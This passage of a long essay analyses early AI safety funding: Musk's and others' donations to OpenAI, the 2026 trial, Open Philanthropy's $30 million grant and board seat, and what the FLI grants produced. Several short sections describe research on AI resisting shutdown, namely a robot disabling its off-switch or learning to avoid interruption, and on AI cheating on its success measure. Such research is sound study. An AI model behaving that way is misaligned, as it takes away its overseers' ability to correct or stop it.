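| Total | $133.2 million | Donations to the end of 2021 |

The figure for everyone else could be off by several million dollars, because it assumes that Good Ventures paid its whole grant and that the total includes both the forgiven loan and Musk's rent.

Newell, who runs the games company Valve, gave about two-fifths of what OpenAI raised in 2018, but the public knew little about the gift until the trial. Taran (2026), in *Gabe Newell Donated $20 Million to OpenAI in 2018*, reported from the court papers that Newell was also the only member of an "informal advisory board".

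Other major donors included Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. Both had given to MIRI for years, so the field's small group of donors was now funding AI development as well as research on its dangers.

OpenAI was a pure nonprofit until March 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm. Musk was still paying its rent then, and went on to pay about $5 million more. Good Ventures may also have paid its last $10 million after that date. If so, the pure nonprofit received at most about $118 million.

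### Tracing Musk's share

Musk used to say that he had put $100 million into OpenAI, but by May 2023 he was saying $50 million, according to *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023). The figure in his lawsuit was $38 million.

According to a court order in the case, reproduced by FindLaw, Musk paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space from September 2016 to September 2020, gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017", and contributed about $260,000 in Tesla cars and upgrades. He can't have made the quarterly payment throughout both years, because eight payments would come to $40 million, more than his entire contribution. Five payments ($25 million) plus the rent and cars come to $37.96 million, almost exactly the court's total.

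Reporters had found much less in public filings. According to CCStartup, TechCrunch could trace one disclosed cash gift of $10 million from the Musk Foundation in 2016. It thought Musk had probably given another $5 million through the same route, plus the cars. The two cash gifts would total about 40% of $38 million.

The gap exists because Musk gave through intermediaries. At first OpenAI was still waiting for its tax exemption, so he gave through YC.org, a charity that passed the money on. After OpenAI became exempt, he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, whose filings don't show which customer recommended a gift. The Verge lists Fidelity's charitable fund as a major donor under its own name, but at least some of that money was probably Musk's, and adding it all to his $38 million would count that part twice.

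### What the trial added

Witnesses at the trial in April and May 2026 explained why the quarterly payments stopped. In September 2017 Musk wrote to Altman that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until its leaders made a firm commitment to stay. He told them to continue as a nonprofit or do something on their own (Fortune, 2025). In an email relayed by AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, wrote that funding would be "on pause until they came to terms on the right path".

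OpenAI's account is different. It says everyone involved, including Musk, had concluded that a nonprofit could never raise the billions of dollars a year it would need for computing. Musk wanted a majority of the shares in the new business, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld money while they argued about it. His email supports his claim that he insisted on a nonprofit, but that insistence could also have been a negotiating position. Either way, he had leverage, because he had been supplying cash at a rate of $20 million a year and no known contract obliged him to continue.

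Altman testified that the pause left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and running costs until other money arrived. Musk kept paying the rent, which he said was $3 million a year, and said he gave over $10 million after receiving assurances that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit (*Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, The Verge). If he was counting from the autumn of 2017, most of the $10 million must have been rent.

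The evidence about conditions on Musk's gifts was more damaging to him. OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on the money, and none could, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). The witnesses included Musk's chief of staff and two of his advisers, including Birchall, who had no obvious reason to help OpenAI. Still, a donor can reasonably expect a charity to stick to its stated purpose without writing that into every gift. Musk compared his position to that of someone who funds an organisation to save the Amazon rainforest and sees it become a lumber company.

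On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (The Daily Record, 2026, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*), and she adopted it two days later. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), because the verdict form required jurors to decide first whether he had met the time limit and to stop there if he had not. Whether OpenAI's early donations bound it to remain a nonprofit is therefore still an open legal question.

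Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). He first asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on these claims, since he would normally have to wait for the rest of the case to finish before appealing. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis from after 10 August, reported that she had not yet granted it and that he had not filed an appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

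The remaining claims in the case concern competition between AI companies, including whether OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft shut out rivals such as Musk's xAI. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about those claims and appointed a mediator. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in a separate antitrust case in Texas, with a trial due to start on 15 March 2027. Neither case is likely to produce much more information about the donations.

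### What Open Philanthropy bought for $30 million

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a much larger proposal, which it announced in March 2017, to give OpenAI $10 million a year in general support for three years. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

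Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly that it was paying for influence. It thought an unrestricted donation would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant "hinges on" what it could gain from the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He would encourage alignment research (on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) where he saw promising work to do, along with analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as FHI.

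Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation outside universities and government that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, though Vicarious, a more secretive American company, might have. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence on events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead. A specific line of safety research might turn out to address the wrong problem, but it expected that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to whatever happened.

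OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had not always agreed. At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might increase them if it became important to keep some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI had since published material closer to the view that wide distribution might increase the risks. It was also less committed to openness than its name suggested. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told Musk in an email that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

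The size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI surprised people. It was nearly four times everything Open Philanthropy had committed to AI safety in 2015 and 2016, and would have paid for five centres like CHAI. Open Philanthropy wrote that it could not fully explain its thinking in public. One reason it gave was that it disliked providing too much of any organisation's income, and OpenAI had other large donors, which was less true of Open Philanthropy's other grantees in the field.

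### The personal ties

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI by then, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant's page.

The advisers' role is more worrying than the shared house. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought, and two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI now worked for one of them. Few people would have disputed that OpenAI was a leading laboratory, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. But it did not publish what they said, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone without a connection to OpenAI thought a $30 million partnership was a good idea.

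Open Philanthropy also saw the informal relationships as an advantage, because they would help the two organisations communicate. That's plausible, but the relationships could also make it harder for a director to oppose the management, since he might have to criticise his future brother-in-law's employer.

### Was the seat too expensive?

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy's donation was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have been getting something else, which he thought was endorsement. By taking a board seat, Open Philanthropy would lend its reputation to OpenAI as a safety project, and OpenAI would validate Open Philanthropy in return. In his view, the ritual included a "nominal donation" large enough to make Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants look small.

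In 2017 it was reasonable to think the $30 million grant was small for OpenAI, because it was equal to only 3% of the $1 billion pledged. But OpenAI received only $133.2 million of donations, and the grant was equal to 23% of that. One year's instalment of $10 million was a fifth of what OpenAI raised in 2018. The grant may also have brought OpenAI some prestige, but its shortage of cash is enough to explain why it took the money.

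Open Philanthropy could still have paid too much. If the donation would have done $10 million worth of good without the board seat, Karnofsky's influence would have to be worth the other $20 million, more than three and a half times Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI. Start-ups often give large early backers a board seat, so OpenAI might have accepted a smaller donation. Open Philanthropy made the proposal itself and has not said whether it considered offering less.

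The best defence of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is probably that the field had few better uses for the money. MIRI spent less than $2 million in 2016, and new university centres were struggling to hire, so another $30 million for such groups might have sat in reserves for years. This weakens the argument that the money could have funded five more centres, although Open Philanthropy could have kept it until the field had more people to pay.

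### Was it paying for AI development?

The more fundamental objection was that Open Philanthropy was helping to build the technology it feared. Open Philanthropy wrote in its description of the grant that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, and because the grant was for general support, OpenAI could spend it on any of that work. Even Karnofsky's third aim, high-quality basic research, did not distinguish safety research from other AI research.

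Open Philanthropy's answer, in effect, was that OpenAI would matter whether or not Open Philanthropy funded it, so someone who cared about the risks should be present when it made decisions. The prediction that OpenAI would matter has held up. Brockman testified in 2026 that the OpenAI foundation's stake in the company was worth over $150 billion. A defender could add that $30 million was trivial next to the billions a year OpenAI already thought it would need, and that other donors, such as Reid Hoffman and Newell, were willing to fund it.

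But the evidence against Ben Hoffman's argument also makes this objection harder to dismiss. If $10 million a year mattered to OpenAI, the grant gave Open Philanthropy some bargaining power and paid for a meaningful amount of AI research when OpenAI was short of cash. OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant, but the money may well have let it keep researchers or computing power that it would otherwise have had to give up in 2017 and 2018.

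Whether the trade was worthwhile therefore depends on what Karnofsky changed. Open Philanthropy planned brief yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years. Renewal would depend mainly on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk "and/or" whether the partnership was visibly pushing it that way. This was a fairly forgiving test, because OpenAI could meet the first criterion even if Karnofsky had influenced nothing.

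### Safety teams at the companies

In a post for AI Impacts, Farquhar estimated that DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents working on safety at the end of 2016, probably the second-largest technical group after MIRI, and that there were 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. These figures may include several people working on safety part-time.

The DeepMind figure came from what he had heard about hiring, and the company had not confirmed it. His wording also leaves it unclear whether 0.5 to 1.5 is for OpenAI and Google Brain each or for both together. The three laboratories had between 4 and 7 full-time equivalents if it is for each, and between 3.5 and 5.5 if it is for both together. Such small numbers change quickly, and by March 2017 Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI, where they would have exceeded his highest figure for the company if they had spent all their time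 on safety.

Farquhar didn't name the researchers who had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FLI and FHI. Christiano was at Berkeley when he won $50,000 in FLI's 2015 competition, and less than two years later he was at OpenAI. Amodei, by contrast, came to OpenAI from another company laboratory, Google Brain.

These moves had advantages that spending figures don't show. A safety researcher inside a leading laboratory could talk every day to the people building the systems, and Farquhar thought someone could conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere. He also thought a few large teams might stay in touch more easily than dozens of small groups. However, the companies had not publicly committed to keep growing their teams, and a nonprofit that lost an experienced researcher had to find another in a field with very few.

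### How a job move looks like growth

Suppose a researcher costs a nonprofit $75,000 a year, including overheads, and then takes a job at DeepMind. Farquhar's method would value her time there at $300,000 a year. The table shows a few possibilities.

| Situation | Full-time safety researchers | Measured spending |
|---|---|---|
| She works at the nonprofit | 1 | $75,000 |
| She moves and keeps working only on safety | 1 | $300,000 |
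| She moves and spends half her time on safety | 0.5 | $150,000 |
| She moves full-time and the nonprofit replaces her | 2 | $375,000 |

In the second row, spending quadruples without any extra research time. In the third, spending doubles while the time spent on safety halves. Even when the nonprofit finds a replacement, spending grows fivefold and the number of researchers only doubles.

Farquhar's estimate of company spending rose by $0.90 million in 2016, or three full-time researchers at $300,000 each. If all three had left nonprofit jobs at $75,000 and nobody had replaced them, the field's measured spending would have risen by $675,000, about a fifth of its total growth that year, with no new researchers. The true share was probably smaller, since some of the three may have been new to the subject and MIRI kept growing.

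Some of the extra $225,000 per person is a real increase in research resources, because Farquhar's $300,000 includes computing. A researcher who tests safety methods on large neural networks needs expensive machines and may get much more done with them. A researcher who works on mathematical proofs would produce about as much as before, for a higher salary.

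## What the grants produced

Total spending on AI safety doesn't show how much research donors got for their money. In April 2017, when the projects funded by FLI's 2015 competition had been running for about a year and a half, Open Philanthropy published a review of what the competition had achieved. Most of the judgements came from Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel, who had both worked on the competition, though they claimed fairly little credit for it.

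### Open Philanthropy's view of the 37 projects

Open Philanthropy sorted the projects into groups but mostly avoided naming them, so as not to harm anyone's reputation.

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Especially good for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety grow |
| Promising | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition; it might have funded them itself |
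| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some might have happened anyway; it would probably not have wanted to fund them |
| Effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| Rationality training | 2 | Likely to be valuable |
| Not described | 8 | None given |

The last row is correct only if no project belongs to two groups. Open Philanthropy did not say what it thought of these eight projects, but it would presumably have mentioned any that impressed it.

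It clearly welcomed 13 of the 37, just over a third, which is a respectable share for a funder that expects most of its grants to fail. But these were opinions about how promising the projects looked, and Dewey had little confidence in those opinions because he had not studied the projects in depth.

MIRI, AI Impacts and FHI are obvious candidates for the effective altruism row. All three were already working on AI risk and would have asked other donors for money if FLI had turned them down, so FLI's grants may have mainly saved those donors money.

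One of the two training grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality for a workshop for 45 AI students, and the other went to SPARC, the Center's summer programme for gifted high-school students. Open Philanthropy later funded both separately. It was probably too early to judge SPARC by its effect on AI safety, since its students had only just started university, if they had started at all.

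### Projects that owed their money to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy read the first-year reports of the eight or so projects that had been below the funding cut-off until it contributed $1,186,000. It concluded that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It was not certain that all eight had depended on its money, but if they had, it paid about $198,000 for each project that went well, not counting Lempel's time.

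The reports are weak evidence of what the grants produced. Grantees wrote them while FLI was deciding each year whether to renew their funding, so they had a strong incentive to sound successful.

Open Philanthropy claimed most of the credit for another four projects, which Dario Amodei had argued for in the first round of review. Some of these may be among the eight, so its involvement may have led to funding for eight to 12 projects. But FLI would probably have spent at least some of the money for Amodei's four on other proposals, in which case the gain is only the difference between his choices and the proposals that would have replaced them.

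Open Philanthropy thought its contribution had probably made little difference to the competition's wider benefits, such as making AI safety look more respectable, because FLI would have gone ahead without it.

### 43 papers and 87 workshops

To give a rough idea of how many researchers had come across AI safety, Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's counts of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, both of which are on the high side.

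The Future of Life Institute's archive page for the competition lists 43 publications. Eight are listed without a journal or conference, including a technical report by Bostrom and several MIRI preprints, though some may have appeared elsewhere. Another seven were workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review. One entry, a report on self-improving programs, dates from 2013, two years before the grants. The institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists only the other 42 but still gives the total as 43.

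The annual report also matches 41 of the 42 papers to 18 of the 37 grants, and lists the other paper without a grant. MIRI's main grant has six papers. Stefano Ermon's grant has four, as does the grant to Francesca Rossi, who studied how to build ethical principles into decision-making software. Paul Christiano's grant has none, although Open Philanthropy had welcomed his project.

The number of papers doesn't measure their quality. MIRI's six include logical induction, the result that later helped it win a much larger grant, and inductive coherence, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found unimpressive. The count also overstates what FLI paid for. MIRI's $250,000 grant covered about 5% of the institute's spending in 2016, if it was spread evenly over three years.

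FLI's grants paid for 15 workshops and five university courses, though the workshop count includes events that grantees only attended. The archive page also lists many talks, such as Stuart Russell's appearances at Davos. At least three of them took place before FLI announced the grant winners, including two that Rossi gave in April and June 2015.

Some of the 15 workshops were substantial. MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series in Berkeley that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Jacob Steinhardt helped organise another, on reliable machine learning, at a leading conference in New York. Open Philanthropy singled it out as good for field-building, though Steinhardt was one of the organisation's advisers. A participant wrote in a report to FLI that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". This is encouraging, but FLI was funding the participant's work.

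### Old research under a new name

Open Philanthropy did not say which projects had made it more worried that researchers were repackaging existing work, but the publication list offers some evidence, mostly circumstantial.

At least six of the papers appeared at conferences in early 2016, within about six months of the grants' start on 1 September 2015. These include two papers on privacy from David Parkes's project and two of Ermon's papers on calculating probabilities. Conferences take months to review submissions, so the researchers must have done much of this work before the money arrived or very soon after.

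Researchers often apply for money to continue work they have already started, so early papers don't prove relabelling. Parkes had also told FLI that he would study privacy. A list of papers can't show whether the grant changed what he did next.

A better example is a paper from Russell's own grant, in which Aijun Bai and Russell group similar situations together so that a program can plan further ahead. FLI described the method as giving artificial agents more foresight. That makes them more capable, and FLI's grants were not supposed to aim at that. But the paper may only have shared staff with the safety project, and grantees tend to report everything connected to a grant.

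Even relabelled research might have helped the field a little, because a respected professor who calls ordinary reliability work "AI safety" makes it easier for a student to do the same. But this helps a funder that wants the subject to look normal much more than one that wants specific problems solved.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The clearest link between a grant and a result is in Russell's project on teaching machines what people value. In his proposal, he promised a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring people's goals from what they do). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, presented that version.

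"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" described the problem of aligning a robot's goals with a person's as a game between the two. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot therefore has a reason to learn, and the person has a reason to teach. Earlier methods assumed that the robot watches someone who acts as though it were not there. The paper proved that such behaviour is generally not the best way to teach the robot.

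In one of its examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.48 to her and a staple 0.52, and the robot initially treats every split of value between the two as equally likely.

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
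|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.04 | 90 staples | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, because they are worth slightly more. The robot learns that she prefers staples but not that the preference is weak, so it makes far too many staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2, as long as the robot infers that her preference is weak.

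*AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) explains how Russell's group applied the same idea to the off-switch problem. A robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it can't achieve anything once somebody turns it off. A robot that is unsure what people want can treat their decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad, which gives it a reason to leave the switch alone.

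The original method for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was practical only for small problems because it needed so much computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and removed the need to assume that the person behaves rationally. The research therefore continued for at least two years after the first paper.

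FLI deserves only part of the credit. The first paper's acknowledgements also list two sources of American military research money, a National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship, a Berkeley programme on automated driving, and CHAI, which Open Philanthropy mainly funded. Russell's proposal shows that he did the research he had promised, but also that he had the idea before FLI paid him. With that many other funders, he could probably have pursued it without FLI's grant. He also won the largest project grant, so he is unlikely to have been one of the eight below the cut-off.

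The grant may have mattered more through teaching. Russell and his colleagues ran a graduate course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016 with about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates. By September, members of the group had been meeting weekly to continue the discussion.

### The survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine years.

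The wording of the question greatly affected the forecasts. Another group, asked a logically similar question about when machines could do every job, estimated a 50% chance within 122 years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines on humanity would be extremely bad, such as extinction. Nearly half thought society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% thought it should give less.

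"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges support from FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy. Katja Grace, one of its authors, had expected AI Impacts' grants from FLI and FHI to last until September 2016, so they could have paid for the survey. But the summary of her proposal describes comparisons between brains and supercomputers and case studies of sudden technological progress, and does not mention a survey. Owain Evans, another author, also had an FLI grant, and the acknowledgement does not specify which grant supported the work.

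The survey was probably one of the competition's more useful products, but it came out too late to be included in the count of 43 papers. If Grace did use FLI's money for it, the grant was useful partly because she was free to do something she had not proposed. The work continued after the grant, with other funders supporting *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers.

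### Interruptible agents and malicious uses

FLI credits the grant for Bostrom's centre with producing "Safely Interruptible Agents", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The paper addresses the risk that a machine that learns by trial and error will learn to avoid being interrupted. If people keep stopping a robot when it goes outdoors, for example, it may learn to stay inside. Armstrong and Orseau proposed a way to keep interruptions from affecting what such a machine learns. FLI thought DeepMind's involvement and the press coverage had made concern about controlling AI more mainstream.

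Both authors already had employers who could support this work. FLI's grant may have made it easier for them to collaborate, but they might well have written something similar without it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), on how people might misuse AI and how to prevent it, has a still weaker link to the grants. At least five of its 26 authors had connections with the 2015 grants. Evans and Heather Roff had grants of their own, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped lead the joint centre, and Steinhardt and Roman Yampolskiy wrote papers that FLI credits to other people's grants. These connections suggest that the competition's participants went on to work together, but not that FLI paid for the report. Many of them worked at FHI and CSER, which had several other funders by then.

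Shared authorship is weak evidence that the competition even brought these people together, because the field was small and most of them would probably have met at one of its conferences anyway.

### Did the competition influence government funders?

Government agencies could afford far more research than FLI. Russell's single application to the NSF for CHAI was for $7–10 million, more than all 37 FLI awards combined. A small change in what such agencies asked for could therefore have mattered more than any of the papers.

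Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had argued for language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, and that Hector Munoz-Avila, the NSF official involved, had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter. The letter drew on a list of research questions later published as the article *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016).

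This is better evidence of the letter's influence than of the grants'. FLI published the letter before it invited any proposals, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition had influenced Munoz-Avila's decision. Russell might have had the same influence anyway, as a senior academic whom the NSF would want to consult. Still, Open Philanthropy became more optimistic about how much academics like Russell could shape government funding calls.

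The case for an effect on DARPA, the American military's research agency, is much weaker. DARPA had started a programme on AI that can explain its decisions. Open Philanthropy thought this might be related to the interest and press coverage around FLI's competition, but said it had no specific information about a connection. A military agency also has its own obvious reasons to want systems whose decisions soldiers can understand.

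Grantees had access to officials. Thomas Dietterich, Manuela Veloso and Peter Asaro took part in White House workshops on AI in the summer of 2016. Russell spoke to the National Intelligence Council, which advises American intelligence leaders. But Dietterich and Russell were prominent enough that they might well have received these invitations without the grants.

### What happened to the grantees

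A short grant could change a researcher's career even if the project produced little. Several winners went on to do more work on AI safety.

Russell is the best-documented case. He opened CHAI in 2016 and was still directing it in 2019. That year, the Carnegie Corporation's *Stuart Russell* described his focus as the long-term future of AI and its relation to humanity. His fellowship project was called "Provably Beneficial AI". Christiano had moved to OpenAI by March 2017. Evans was still at FHI in 2018, when he won a second FLI grant.

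These careers show that people stayed in the field, but all three were already interested in it before the competition. Russell helped write the research priorities that FLI used in its call, and Evans was already associated with FHI. Ermon came from ordinary machine learning, so he would be a more persuasive example if he kept working on alignment after his second FLI grant ended.

The competition may also have benefited people who did not win grants. Open Philanthropy speculated that taking part in the review had made Amodei more engaged with AI safety, but was not confident about this. He later co-founded Anthropic, so even a slight effect on him could have mattered more than most of the projects. But he was already advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk, and nobody knows what he would have done without the review.

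### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

FLI turned down more than 250 applicants. Nobody can say how much difference the money made to the winners without knowing what the rejected applicants did next. No published study appears to have compared the two groups' papers, citations or careers.

The 43 papers come to about 1.2 per project. If similar applicants who were rejected published an average of 0.8 papers on AI safety over the same period, the winners would have written about 30 without the grants, and the grants would account for only 13. If the rejected applicants published as much as the winners, the grants would account for none. It is also hard to tell how much the grants helped the winners' careers, since FLI's panel was trying to pick people who were likely to succeed.

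Comparing all the winners with all the losers would therefore exaggerate the effect. It would be better to compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should have been about equally good. Open Philanthropy's grant made this harder. Without it, FLI would have rejected roughly eight strong proposals only for lack of money, and they would have made an ideal comparison group. The grant let FLI fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group, so the proposals just below the new line were ones the panel considered weaker.

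The groups are also small. If six of eight narrow winners and four of eight narrow losers were still working on AI safety five years later, the difference of two people could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the winners of the grant competition with the rejected applicants would miss any effect the call for proposals had on both groups. Open Philanthropy thought one of the competition's main benefits was to make AI researchers in nearby fields consider what they could do about safety. If writing a proposal drew some rejected applicants into the field, they would look more like the winners, and the competition would seem less useful than it was. Measuring that effect would require comparing the applicants with similar researchers who never applied.

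FLI could still do part of this. It knows who the rejected applicants were and how the panel rated their proposals, and most of their later papers are public. It could count those papers and publish the totals without naming anyone.

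## How concentrated funding affected the choice of research topics

Between 2015 and 2017, people who wanted to work on AI safety had few places to apply for money, so Open Philanthropy and two or three other donors could have influenced what the whole field studied. It is hard to tell how much they did, because deep learning was changing AI research in the same years and would probably have changed safety research too, whoever funded it.

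### How much came from three donors

The main commitments from 2015 to 2017 add up to about $89 million:

| Donor | Purpose | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 30.0 |
| Open Philanthropy | All its other AI safety grants | 21.0 |
| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme centre, over ten years | 15.0 |
| Elon Musk | FLI's grants | 10.0 |
| MIRI's other donors | Mostly general support | 7.8 |
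| Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER | 2.7 |
| European Research Council | FHI | 2.2 |

The figure for MIRI is what it received in those years, minus money from Open Philanthropy and FLI. Most of its other donors paid at once, so their commitments equal their payments. The list leaves out small donors to other groups and whatever companies spent on their own researchers.

Two of the entries are debatable, because OpenAI spent most of its money on making AI more capable and the Leverhulme centre studied many topics besides catastrophe. The next table shows the result with and without these two entries.

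| What is counted | Total | Three largest donors | Open Philanthropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $43.7 million | 77% | 48% |
| The Leverhulme centre only | $58.7 million | 78% | 36% |
| The OpenAI grant only | $73.7 million | 86% | 69% |
| Both | $88.7 million | 86% | 57% |

Open Philanthropy and Musk are always among the top three donors. The other is the Leverhulme Trust if one counts its grant, and Templeton if not.

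The three largest donors supplied at least 77% of the field's money in every version. Open Philanthropy's own share ranges from about a third to more than two-thirds, and whether it alone supplied most of the money depends on whether OpenAI is counted as an AI safety organisation.

Other choices about what to count matter less. Counting another $5 million in small gifts would lower the 77% to 69%. Including Musk's quarterly payments to OpenAI, about $25 million in 2016 and 2017, would raise the highest figure to 90%, but he did not announce them at the time. The $1 billion pledge to OpenAI would make up 92% of the total by itself, and nobody has published how its donors divided it.

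Donors also differed in how much they decided for themselves. Musk left the choice of projects to FLI and its reviewers, and the Leverhulme Trust let the people who ran the centre choose for ten years. At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Tuna approved every grant in 2016, so Open Philanthropy's preferences probably had more effect per dollar than Musk's.

### How a donor can influence research

The most obvious way for a donor to influence research topics is to invite proposals on some and turn down others. A donor can also choose people and let them decide what to study, which still affects the topics because a machine-learning professor and a logician will pick different ones. Researchers may avoid conclusions that they think would lose them a grant, in which case the donor rewards agreement, perhaps without meaning to. A large donor may also attract other funders to a subject or lead them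 to think their money isn't needed there.

A funder's choices of topics and people should be visible in its calls for proposals and lists of awards. It is much harder to detect whether a funder rewards agreement with its views, because there is no record of the proposals that researchers were afraid to write.

### The turn towards machine learning

In 2014 MIRI did most of the field's technical research and paid little attention to deep learning. In June 2016 six researchers proposed a different agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked how to stop a machine from causing harmful side effects, cheating on its measure of success or taking dangerous risks while it learns. They also asked how people could supervise a system without checking every decision, and how it could cope with situations unlike those in its training. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics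 Research* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research programme.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, four of whom (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were the advisers who assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy the same year. Karnofsky had already listed many of the same problems in his case for making AI risk a priority, and Open Philanthropy added a link to the paper on 24 June.

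Open Philanthropy seems to have taken its ideas for research topics mainly from researchers, though it can look as if the donor chose the field's topics. In 2015, before Open Philanthropy had a programme of AI grants, Amodei and Steinhardt were already recommending research similar to that in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Amodei also worked at Google Brain when the paper came out, so he did not need a grant to write it.

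However, Open Philanthropy did choose whom to listen to. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes Karnofsky's conclusion that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He could think of nobody who had clearly put more thought into these risks than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. A donor who funds cancer research can ask oncologists which projects are good, but a donor in a field with no recognised experts has to decide who counts as one, and that decision affects every later grant.

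The grants changed the balance of topics slowly. The terms of FLI's competition put off some deep learning researchers, and only one of the projects it funded mentioned a deep network in its title. Farquhar wrote for AI Impacts in February 2017 that MIRI's agenda was still the field's largest coherent research project. He wanted more established AI researchers to take up the machine learning approach of *Concrete Problems*, for the sake of diversity.

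### Would deep learning have changed the field anyway?

Researchers would probably have taken up technical safety without concentrated funding, at least in the long run. Progress in deep learning persuaded Karnofsky that transformative AI might come within 20 years, and it was also attracting computer scientists who had never heard of him. Companies had their own reasons to study the reliability of the systems they were building, and did not need grants to do it. Farquhar estimated that in 2016 they already spent more on technical safety research than universities did.

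The timing also favours this explanation. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the field's main turn towards large neural networks to 2020 and 2021, several years after the first big grants, when it had become clear how much such networks could do. Work on foundations and strategy makes up 67% of the events in its database for 2005 to 2013 and 6% for 2024 to 2026. (These percentages depend on what the author chose to record, and recent years have far more entries.)

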